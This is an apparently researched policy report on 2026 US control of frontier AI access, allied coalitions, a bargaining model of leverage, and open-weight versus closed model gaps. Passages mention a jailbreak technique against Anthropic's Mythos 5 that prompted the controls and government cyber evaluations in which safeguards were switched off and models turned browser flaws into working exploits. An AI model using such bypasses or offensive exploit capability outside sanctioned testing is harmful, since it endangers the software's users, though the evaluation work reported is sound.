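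After the exception for foreign employees, access depended on a user's employer instead of their nationality. A British engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 again, while engineers at a bank in London could not. This makes some sense for security because Washington can supervise American banks more easily than foreign ones. It also meant that the first exceptions did not help allied governments.

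On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The company had also made broader commitments to give the government earlier access to important new models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, set up teams to work on shared government priorities, and provide computing power for government testing and research.

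Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply them, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on access for international Glasswing partners, so Washington kept its influence over which customers got the model.

### Control without a licence

OpenAI also limited access to its next model, though without an export order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the American list for Mythos 5, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this. OpenAI went along with the process but objected to it becoming the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, Axios reported at the time.

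This was formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, but it did not create a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, doubts that OpenAI felt free to refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Some of Trump's allies also disliked the policy. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the best American models departed from Trump's own strategy (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

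Washington still controlled allied access when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Politico reported before the summit that Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because the United States was deciding which allies got the most advanced models. The story described a source of pressure rather than a demand. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Politico's report and adds that the official agenda would barely mention the subject.

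*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), published by CNBC on 17 July, reported that the White House had begun to choose which companies and other organisations could use new models. It cited two people familiar with the matter. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's agreement before adding partners to a launch, according to Quartz's (2026) account of the CNBC story. The White House called participation voluntary, and one of its officials denied that it approved private companies' releases.

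The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when the Commerce Department issued a list of permitted users for Mythos 5 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to customers vetted by the government. The government probably became involved in choosing users earlier than CNBC reported. CNBC wrote that the companies had decided who got access until then, but officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations before the directive.

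Allied access remained uneven in the autumn. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Financial Times reported that no company had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did receive it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist in line with the administration. Yet only days earlier, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, when it was no longer the newest version.

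Britain's exclusion does not seem to have become a rule. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported results from a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

The criteria for access are still unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes how companies were competing to join a "trusted partner" programme that they did not understand. The same outlet reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. An ally that wants early access to an American model therefore has to persuade both a company and the US government, without published rules for either.

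### Did Washington ask its allies for anything?

On the public record, the June directive cut off access for security reasons and had diplomatic effects, but it was not a bargain with other states. Washington made demands of Anthropic, but there is no documented demand on an allied government, so the case fails the first condition of the test. It also fails the others, because the known demands concerned the models' safety and no ally could have regained access by changing a law or signing a trade deal. The controls ended after Anthropic improved its safeguards and made promises to the US government.

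The handling of GPT-5.6 also suggests that officials were worried about what people could do with the models, though they may have exaggerated the danger. OpenAI withheld that model from most Americans as well as from foreigners, and withholding a model from Americans gives the US government no leverage over other countries.

The South Korean case is less clear-cut. Washington asked Anthropic to cut off a South Korean telecommunications company because of its suspected Chinese ties. It had similarly pressed the Emirati company G42 to loosen its ties with China, but in that case officials told the company what it had to change before it could work with Microsoft. There is no report that officials asked the South Korean government or the telecommunications company to do anything to keep access to Mythos.

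The European Union came closest to a bargain. An EU delegation was in Washington around the start of July to prepare a technology dialogue expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The Trump administration had long criticised Europe's AI rules, and Regnier evidently thought it might offer access in exchange for changes to them, though his statement doesn't show that anyone had proposed this.

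The EU had also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, the week before. If it did so to gain access to Mythos, ENISA still had to wait until September. Axios describes the restrictions as part of a "transactional" approach to alliances, but it identifies no case in which an ally gave something up to get a model.

The only suggestion of what Britain could offer in exchange came from Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, who wrote that the country might get access sooner if it censored less online speech. He was not speaking for the government or for Anthropic.

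In June, the US government bargained with Anthropic rather than with another country. It withheld permission for foreign access, the company made commitments, and the government restored permission. Some of the commitments, such as giving the government computing power and showing it threat reports before publication, were not needed to block Amazon's technique, which was the original problem. Anthropic presents part of this as a continuation of existing work, so it is unclear how much the pressure added. Still, the government had found that it could use its export powers over foreign access to influence how an American company released its products at home.

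More documents could change much of this account, because the Commerce Department never published the June letters and the talks on trusted partners took place in private. The conclusion about a country would change if a credible report emerged that its government had joined an approved list after conceding something unrelated to security.

### The damage to trust

Allies objected to having no part in the decision at least as much as to losing access. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technological sovereignty, called the shutdown "another wake-up call" for Europe. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that trusted partners should help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". His government received its upgrade for chips that same month, so even a favoured partner was uneasy about how Washington controlled models.

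Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's leaks that year about American surveillance. President Obama tried to calm the public by saying that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens. Foreign customers concluded that it did apply to them, and some began looking for alternatives to American technology. In Kerry's view, the ban on every foreign national likewise treated allies as adversaries. The surveillance was secret and long-running, whereas the model ban was public and lasted less than three weeks. But foreign customers learned from both that American law could treat them differently without warning, and several governments have since put more effort into alternatives.

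American security analysts also objected that the ban weakened the defences it was meant to protect. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist, makes this argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. The administration had originally planned to let defenders repair as much software as possible before adversaries had similar models. Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind. On those figures, an 18-day shutdown used up roughly 7% to 20% of the head start, although defenders could still use older models. More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives made a similar point when they asked Lutnick to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

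The answer to Ferren depends on what the government did with the 18 days. If officials used them to repair serious weaknesses in national security systems, a short delay might have been justified. The administration has not publicly shown that they did.

Rasser accepts that the government may need to stop a dangerous release but criticises how it acted in this case. One company's unverified warning about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day, and nobody outside the process could check the evidence. He wants Congress to create a review agency with defined emergency powers. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

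The ban also undercut the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad. Applications for its export programme, which bundles chips, models and software for foreign buyers, were due on 30 June, the day the controls ended. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the abrupt cut-off showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind that programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The White House replied that it was balancing innovation against national security. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the same report, thought the ban might be a one-off, but said companies would still need a plan for losing part of their American technology overnight.

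## What do the American and Chinese AI coalitions ask of members?

In late June 2026, while Anthropic's newest models were still off limits to foreigners, American officials were gathering signatures in Washington for a coalition on AI supply chains. Three weeks later, China founded its own coalition in Shanghai. The leader of such a coalition can set terms for continued membership instead of bargaining over each shipment. Neither the texts that America's partners signed nor Beijing's public description of its coalition includes an instruction to avoid the other side. In August, however, Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the US State Department gave members that instruction.

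### Pax Silica

The American coalition is called Pax Silica. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it on 12 December 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. India signed in February 2026, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are also members. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The National (2026) reported that the coalition had 24 member countries by then.

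Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is about a page and a half long. They agree to work together on the whole supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. They also agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", tighten investment security and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The declaration is loosely worded ("encourage", "seek", "intend") and sets no deadlines, quantities or penalties. Some of these commitments could still be expensive. A Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for example, loses Chinese customers whenever Japan matches an American export control.

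In return, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They don't define "trusted partner", and they promise only to try, so the declaration doesn't entitle any member to chips.

Most of the more concrete benefits are still plans. Members can join shared investment projects, and Helberg has announced the Pax Pass scheme for partners that ship AI hardware through Panama. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama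 contract. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, found the aims sensible but saw no clear public-private partnerships behind them, and wanted to see mineral contracts signed or ground broken by the coalition's first anniversary.

Membership in the American coalition has not protected anyone from American controls. The June directive on Anthropic's models applied to founding members as well as everyone else. When allies sought to regain access, they discussed a separate "trusted partners" scheme at the G7, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes. Singapore signed a further Pax Silica declaration on 15 November 2026, and four days later the Commerce Department's new rule required licences for advanced chips going there. The same list includes Indonesia and Brazil, which had joined China's coalition, so the department was evidently not sorting countries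 by coalition.

*Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that the coalition divides America's partners into allies, who help build the technology, and clients, who buy it on transactional terms. That may describe the coalition's ambition better than its practice so far, because Singapore is a founding ally by this account, yet its companies now need the paperwork expected of a client.

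Thirty-five governments signed a looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, at the June summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Bahrain's ambassador signed although the coalition had not yet admitted his country, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The signatories support "pro-growth" regulation of AI. This is the closest either text comes to a political concession, since how a country regulates AI at home has little to do with whether its chips are safe from smugglers. But the statement does not make supply conditional on such regulation, and a government could sign without changing its laws.

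### The American AI Exports Program

Pax Silica is an agreement among governments, while the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes sales of the technology itself. Groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department and name the countries they want to sell to. Each package must contain everything a buyer needs to run AI: chips, servers, data storage, cloud services, networking, systems for preparing data, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as healthcare, education or farming. If the department selects a package, federal agencies can support it with loans, guarantees, equity investment or feasibility studies.

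The conditions in Trump's order apply to the sellers. They must comply with American export controls, so a package with federal backing may still need a chip licence. The order makes no political demand of the buyer's government.

Buying AI technology as a package creates the dependence. A health ministry that rents American cloud computing and runs a Chinese open-weight model on it can replace either one. If it instead buys chips, cloud, model and hospital software as a single American package, it relies on American law at every layer, and replacing one part may mean rebuilding the others.

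The administration presents the programme as a route to independence. At a summit in India in February 2026, American officials offered allies "sovereign AI technologies" and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The claim of independence is partly true, because a country that owns its data centre decides who uses it and where the data stays, but the country does not control whether it receives the next generation of chips.

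The signatories of the June statement will also look into exporting an AI "stack" together, so a South Korean memory maker or an Emirati data-centre company might sell alongside American firms. A partner that helps supply the stack has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but it would also be harder for Washington to replace.

### China's coalition

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly", and China offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The proposal did not win formal approval that year, but representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a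 treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories. Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan also signed. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Brunei, Iran and Georgia, followed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica. It is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement and a headquarters in Shanghai, whereas Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration. WAICO's stated purpose is international cooperation and global governance of AI, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions no duty to buy Chinese technology or refuse American technology. By joining, members support Beijing's claim that governments should write AI's rules together, in a body China hosts. The United States rejects that approach, so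 joining is a political act even if it requires nothing else of members.

The offer matches what many governments say they want. Consultations before one of 2026's international AI meetings drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports.

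Open-weight models are the most valuable thing China offers members, and Xi Jinping promoted them when he launched WAICO. China can give them away despite having few chips to spare, because each extra download costs the developer almost nothing. They work poorly for coercion, because nobody can recall them once they are released. China gains users, goodwill and influence over technical habits, but has no guarantee that these will benefit it later.

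By the summer of 2026, Beijing was weighing restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to a Reuters report that the South African site TechCentral republished. Reuters linked the discussions to China's national security agenda but reported no decision and no demand on any foreign government. On this evidence, the restrictions would withhold access rather than use it to bargain.

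If China went ahead, it would gain the hold over future releases that Woodward and Rogoyski warn about. But it would also damage its pitch to WAICO's members, who joined a body that promised to share. In November the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the American coalition of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and argued that algorithms rely on open-source collaboration (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026)). China would struggle to repeat this argument while withholding its own best models.

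### The draft letter

Helberg at first told partners that they could work with both sides. At a Washington think tank in January 2026, he said he wasn't interested in a "purity test" because anyone who applied one "would quickly run out of friends" (Fortune, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, 2026). Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and as of August it was the only country known to belong to both.

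On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote, and they urged governments to "choose deliberately". Without naming China, they described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that a country could not hold alongside membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official anonymously told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

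This condition was new, as neither the declaration nor the June statement mentions joining other organisations. The founders could have written an exclusivity clause and did not, although one could argue that joining a Chinese-led body exposes a member to the "undue influence" that the declaration warns against. Kazakhstan broke no written promise when its minister signed in Shanghai. Until Washington sends the letter or amends the declaration, exclusivity remains an expectation that the press has reported but governments have not agreed to.

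The letter would also affect its addressees differently. For Japan or Kazakhstan, exclusion would mean losing membership. Bahrain was not a member when it signed the statement, so for a country in its position the letter would set a condition for joining.

The draft letter had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. There is no public record that they have sent it, which is probably why the 35 governments have not formally replied. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", China's embassy said that politicising technology would stifle progress, and Kazakhstan's embassy did not answer. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, describes the draft as an attempt to make up for the coalition's lack of binding rules.

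Kazakhstan still seems to belong to both coalitions. On 22 October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* described it as a member of both and defended its decision to join them.

Washington's next public step was to convene a smaller group of ten countries, which signed a San Francisco Declaration on 15 November at what the State Department called a founders' retreat. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the seven original members plus India, Qatar and the UAE. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that they also aim to stop the unauthorised transfer of sensitive knowledge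 and rely less on outside suppliers. News accounts of the text mention no ban on joining WAICO.

Kazakhstan was not among the ten, but neither were the EU and most other members, so its absence doesn't prove it was being punished. But an inner circle would let Washington keep sensitive work away from countries that hedge, without expelling them. Five of the ten (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the capped middle tier of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, so the circle is not limited to America's oldest allies.

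### Would the letter be a bargaining chip?

On the public record, the letter fails the four-part test because the test requires a supplier to have made a demand, and Washington is not known to have made this one. The leak makes the failure less clear, since all 35 governments could read the letter's main sentences in the news and an official confirmed the thinking behind them. But a government that left WAICO because of an unsent draft would be guessing at what Washington wanted.

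If the department did send the letter, its demand would easily meet the requirement of going beyond the risk posed by the item, because membership in WAICO does not give Chinese engineers access to a data centre. The best security argument for the demand is that a country in both groups might pass on what it heard in Pax Silica's meetings. This argument would become stronger as the working groups began to share details about vulnerable infrastructure, but Washington could address that risk more narrowly by limiting what it shares or asking for rules on confidential information. The official who spoke to Reuters objected to countries endorsing China's "competing vision for AI" and did not make the security argument.

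The letter would still not make access to chips, cloud contracts or models depend on compliance, because the reported penalty is exclusion from the coalition, which does not supply them. An excluded country would lose meetings, investment projects and perhaps faster shipping through Panama. It could still buy American chips under the same rules, unless the Commerce Department changed them. For the same reason, a country that complied would secure very little beyond its seat and the promise that others will "endeavor" to share.

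One licensing decision could change this assessment. If Kazakhstan's government asked for 20,000 chips, American officials replied that it could have them once it left WAICO, and the chips were then delivered, all four conditions would hold.

### How courted states bargain

Kazakhstan has been able to hold out because Washington wants its critical minerals, of which it has large reserves. One purpose of Pax Silica is to reduce dependence on China for these minerals, and expelling Kazakhstan would push a supplier towards China. RUSI's commentary adds that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference in July that no country "should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* expresses less confidence that Kazakhstan can keep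 balancing between the two powers, given the signals from Washington.

India has joined only the American coalition, Pax Silica. Washington did not invite it to the founding summit in December 2025, but the US ambassador announced in January that an invitation would follow. India signed in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the signing as a sign that the two countries were resetting ties after a turbulent year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some Indian observers saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If they are right, India has a defensive reason to be a member, regardless of what the coalition funds. The timing also helped, because the White House was promoting its exports at India's own summit that week and could use the signature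 of such a large country.

The Gulf monarchies bargain with money. When the UAE's foreign ministry promised "unwavering commitment" to Pax Silica, it mentioned investments first (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*). The chips the UAE gained came through its separate deal with Washington. A Gulf ruler could fairly conclude that negotiating directly gets more than joining a coalition, although joining requires little and avoids giving offence.

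Both coalitions have Southeast Asian members. Singapore co-founded Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei have signed WAICO's agreement. Fortune's commentary argues that the region can still hedge if it organises first. That argument has some merit, because together its governments could offer ports, factories and hundreds of millions of users, whereas each now deals with Washington and Beijing alone. But its governments want different things. Singapore's data centres need the newest American chips, while a free Chinese model may be worth more to Laos than a place in the queue for those chips.

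Domestic politics can limit what a government has to offer, as in the Philippines, where the coalition's plans include a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August, and that tens of thousands of people were demonstrating against the project when the ten governments signed in San Francisco. Providing land for a hub is more visible to voters than signing a declaration, and so politically harder.

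## When does control over AI access give a supplier leverage?

Controlling access to AI gives a supplier leverage over other countries only if they would lose a lot without it and believe that giving in will let them keep it. Washington's documented bargains with other states over AI access have all concerned chips rather than models. This is true even though most countries that use American AI should be easy to pressure, because they have neither minerals to bargain with, as Kazakhstan does, nor money, as the Gulf monarchies do.

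### Hubs and chokepoints

The best-known theory of this kind of power comes from two political scientists, Farrell and Newman (2019), who call it "weaponized interdependence". They start by observing that global networks tend to become concentrated. Newcomers usually connect to the members that already have the most connections, because other users are there and the information tends to be best. Over time a few members become hubs that everyone else has to go through.

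One of their two main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted faster and more secure payments, but they accidentally created a system that governments could use to watch or block much of the world's banking.

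A state with authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect". Both require legal or physical control of the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that can give orders to whoever runs it. In finance, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. On the internet, American agencies could obtain data from American companies but had no comparable power to make them cut off another country.

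Until June 2026, hosted AI models were in much the same position as the internet. That month, the directive on Anthropic's models showed that a government can sometimes use a chokepoint before it has clear legal power to do so.

The theory fits chips better than models. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks are on it, but a hospital in Poland gains little when a hospital in Korea uses the same model, so it can switch without persuading anyone else to. Chipmakers are closer to a hub, because most of the world's AI companies depend on the same few manufacturers. For models, an older idea that Farrell and Newman distinguish from their own is more useful. It holds that a state is vulnerable when it relies on another for something it cannot readily replace.

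A chokepoint also does not always produce leverage. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives. But a government can also use a chokepoint purely to deny access, as Washington did when it first restricted chips for China. It gains no bargaining advantage in that case because it is not offering a bargain.

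### Why a threat needs a promise

Scholars have mostly explained whether coercion succeeds by how severe and believable the threat is. Pauly (2024) argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that the target must also believe it can avoid the punishment by complying. If it expects to be punished either way, it has no reason to comply.

Pauly studies the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Iran accepted limits on the programme in return for relief from sanctions, but in May 2018 the Trump administration left the agreement and reimposed the sanctions. Other governments could reasonably conclude that an American promise might not outlast the president who made it.

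Suppliers cannot easily gain leverage by making stronger threats, because the target also needs assurance that it will be spared if it complies. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book on coercion, argues that the steps that make a threat more credible and severe also undermine this assurance. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* links the credibility of an assurance to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A supplier that can switch off a model within hours can make a serious threat, but it can also use the same threat next month to back a new demand. American export licences raise the same problem, since the government may revoke them "without notice".

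*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Carnegie Endowment and Stanford summary of a June 2026 expert workshop, found that other countries often do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, which weakens proposals to guarantee them access to frontier models in exchange for security commitments. Without trust, it concluded, assurances matter less than whether each side can hurt the other. The Dutch government could respond if Washington broke a promise, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, but most recipients have no comparable leverage.

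### A simple bargaining condition

A little arithmetic can show how these pieces fit together. The condition below is an illustration and not an established result. It has five quantities:

- V is the yearly value of access, over and above the best alternative.
- T is the number of years the recipient would need to replace that access.
- C is the cost of doing what the supplier demands.
- p is the chance that the supplier cuts the recipient off if it refuses.
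- q is the chance that supply continues if it complies.

A cut-off costs the recipient V for each year until it has a replacement, so the total loss is V × T. If the recipient refuses, it suffers that loss with probability p:

Expected cost of refusing = p × V × T

If it complies, it pays C for certain. It may still lose access, with probability 1 − q:

Expected cost of complying = C + (1 − q) × V × T

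The recipient complies when complying is cheaper:

C + (1 − q) × V × T < p × V × T

Moving the V × T terms to one side gives the condition:

(p + q − 1) × V × T > C

The term in brackets is the amount by which compliance reduces the chance of a cut-off. Multiplying it by the size of the loss gives the most that the recipient would concede.

Suppose access is worth $2 billion a year more than the alternative and would take half a year to replace, so a cut-off would cost the recipient $1 billion. If the probability of a cut-off after refusal (p) is 0.6, refusing has an expected cost of $0.6 billion. If the probability of continued supply after compliance (q) is 0.9, a recipient that complies still faces an expected loss of $0.1 billion, so it would concede at most $0.5 billion. If q falls to 0.5, the most it would concede drops by four-fifths to $0.1 billion, even though the threat is as strong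 as before.

The same example illustrates the assurance dilemma. Suppose the supplier gives itself new emergency powers, which raise p from 0.6 to 0.9 but make its promises less believable, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6. The most the recipient would concede is still $0.5 billion.

Under denial, compliance makes no difference. In June 2026 foreign governments lost access to Anthropic's models whatever they did, so p was 1, q was 0, and the bracketed term was zero. The directive caused foreigners losses but gave Washington no leverage over their governments, at least while it lasted.

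The condition's most serious omission is probably repeated demands. A recipient that concedes $0.4 billion this year still depends on the supplier next year, when the supplier can ask again. Conceding the same amount three years in a row would cost it $1.2 billion. Refusing at the start would cost at most $1 billion, even if cut-off were certain, and would end its dependence on that supplier. So a government that expects more demands may refuse one that looks affordable.

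Other omissions could raise or lower the supplier's leverage. The condition assumes that a government is indifferent to risk, though one whose power grid depends on a model might concede more to avoid even a small chance of losing it. The condition also assigns a monetary value to everything the supplier might demand, but the European Commission's statement that its laws are "not up for negotiation" suggests that some concessions do political harm that money cannot offset. The recipient can also prepare before any threat by keeping a second model ready or storing its data where several providers can use it, which lowers T and makes the threat less worthwhile.

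### How AI differs from a fighter aircraft

Governments have used arms supplies as leverage for much longer than access to AI, though the evidence on how often recipients give way is mixed. Arms and AI access differ in ways that affect every term of the condition for leverage.

| | Fighter aircraft | Chips already delivered | Hosted access | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier take it back? | Not the aircraft, but it can stop parts and support | No, only refuse the next order | Yes, within hours | No |
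| Time to replace | Years | Years, at the scale of a large data centre | Weeks to months | None, as the recipient keeps its copy |
| Monitoring | Inspections, and use is often visible | Site visits, user lists and reports | The provider can record every request | None on private hardware |
| Suppliers | A handful of states | One dominant company, under American law | A few companies, nearly all American at the frontier | Several developers, with the best ones Chinese |

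Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once it arrives, whereas a provider can keep changing what a hosted model does and who may use it. A supplier could therefore make threats much smaller than a complete cut-off, such as giving a country an older version, lowering its usage limits or delaying its upgrades by three months. Carrying out these threats would harm the supplier less, so the recipient has more reason to believe them.

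Supplying military aircraft gives a supplier more leverage than hosting an AI model, but the leverage takes longer to work. An air force denied spare parts can keep flying for a while by stripping some of its planes for parts, but buying a new fleet, retraining pilots and rebuilding workshops takes years. In the worked example, increasing T from half a year to five years would raise the most the recipient would concede from $0.5 billion to $5 billion. Hosted access is easier to withdraw than an aircraft but also much easier to replace, so the ability to switch something off is, on its own, a poor measure of leverage.

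Chips give a supplier leverage mainly before delivery. China has few to spare, so a country that the United States refuses has nowhere else to place a large order. That may explain why the United States has obtained investment promises in exchange for chips but no known concession in exchange for access to a model.

Monitoring helps a supplier enforce conditions on use, such as a ban on designing missiles. It helps much less when the supplier trades access for a political concession, such as the repeal of a tax, because anyone can see whether the tax has been repealed. Monitoring can even weaken the supplier's position, because a defence ministry that thinks a foreign provider can read its requests will value hosted access less and may prefer a weaker model on its own computers.

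How to count suppliers also depends on who makes the threat. When Washington withdrew two Anthropic models in June, customers could fall back on other American models, either Anthropic's older ones or those of OpenAI and Google, so V was fairly small. V would be much larger if Washington withdrew every American frontier model from a country at once. The best alternative would then probably be an open-weight model, and the loss would depend on how good those models are.

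### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed models in general ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had trailed by four months on average since January, a gap about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which is slightly smaller. It takes the scores of leading open-weight models on a combined index of tests and finds when a closed model first matched them. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

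The leading open-weight model is Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that will not use Chinese models for sensitive work therefore faces a gap of about six months. Everyone else would face the same gap if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing their best weights.

The gap has been wider in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the June directive. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of today's leader. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In one, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*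 (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other exercise was the 32-step simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

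These results overstate what an ordinary foreign customer would lose in a cut-off. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off safeguards that block much of this work in the public versions. The comparison is more relevant to vetted defenders, such as the foreign organisations in Anthropic's Glasswing programme, who can get models with fewer restrictions.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since closed much of that gap. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that Washington withheld from foreigners in June. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so a government denied Mythos 5 in June could, less than five months later, have downloaded a model that performed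 comparably on these tests.

American companies had advanced further by then. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, based on a different Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

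### What the gap implies for V and T

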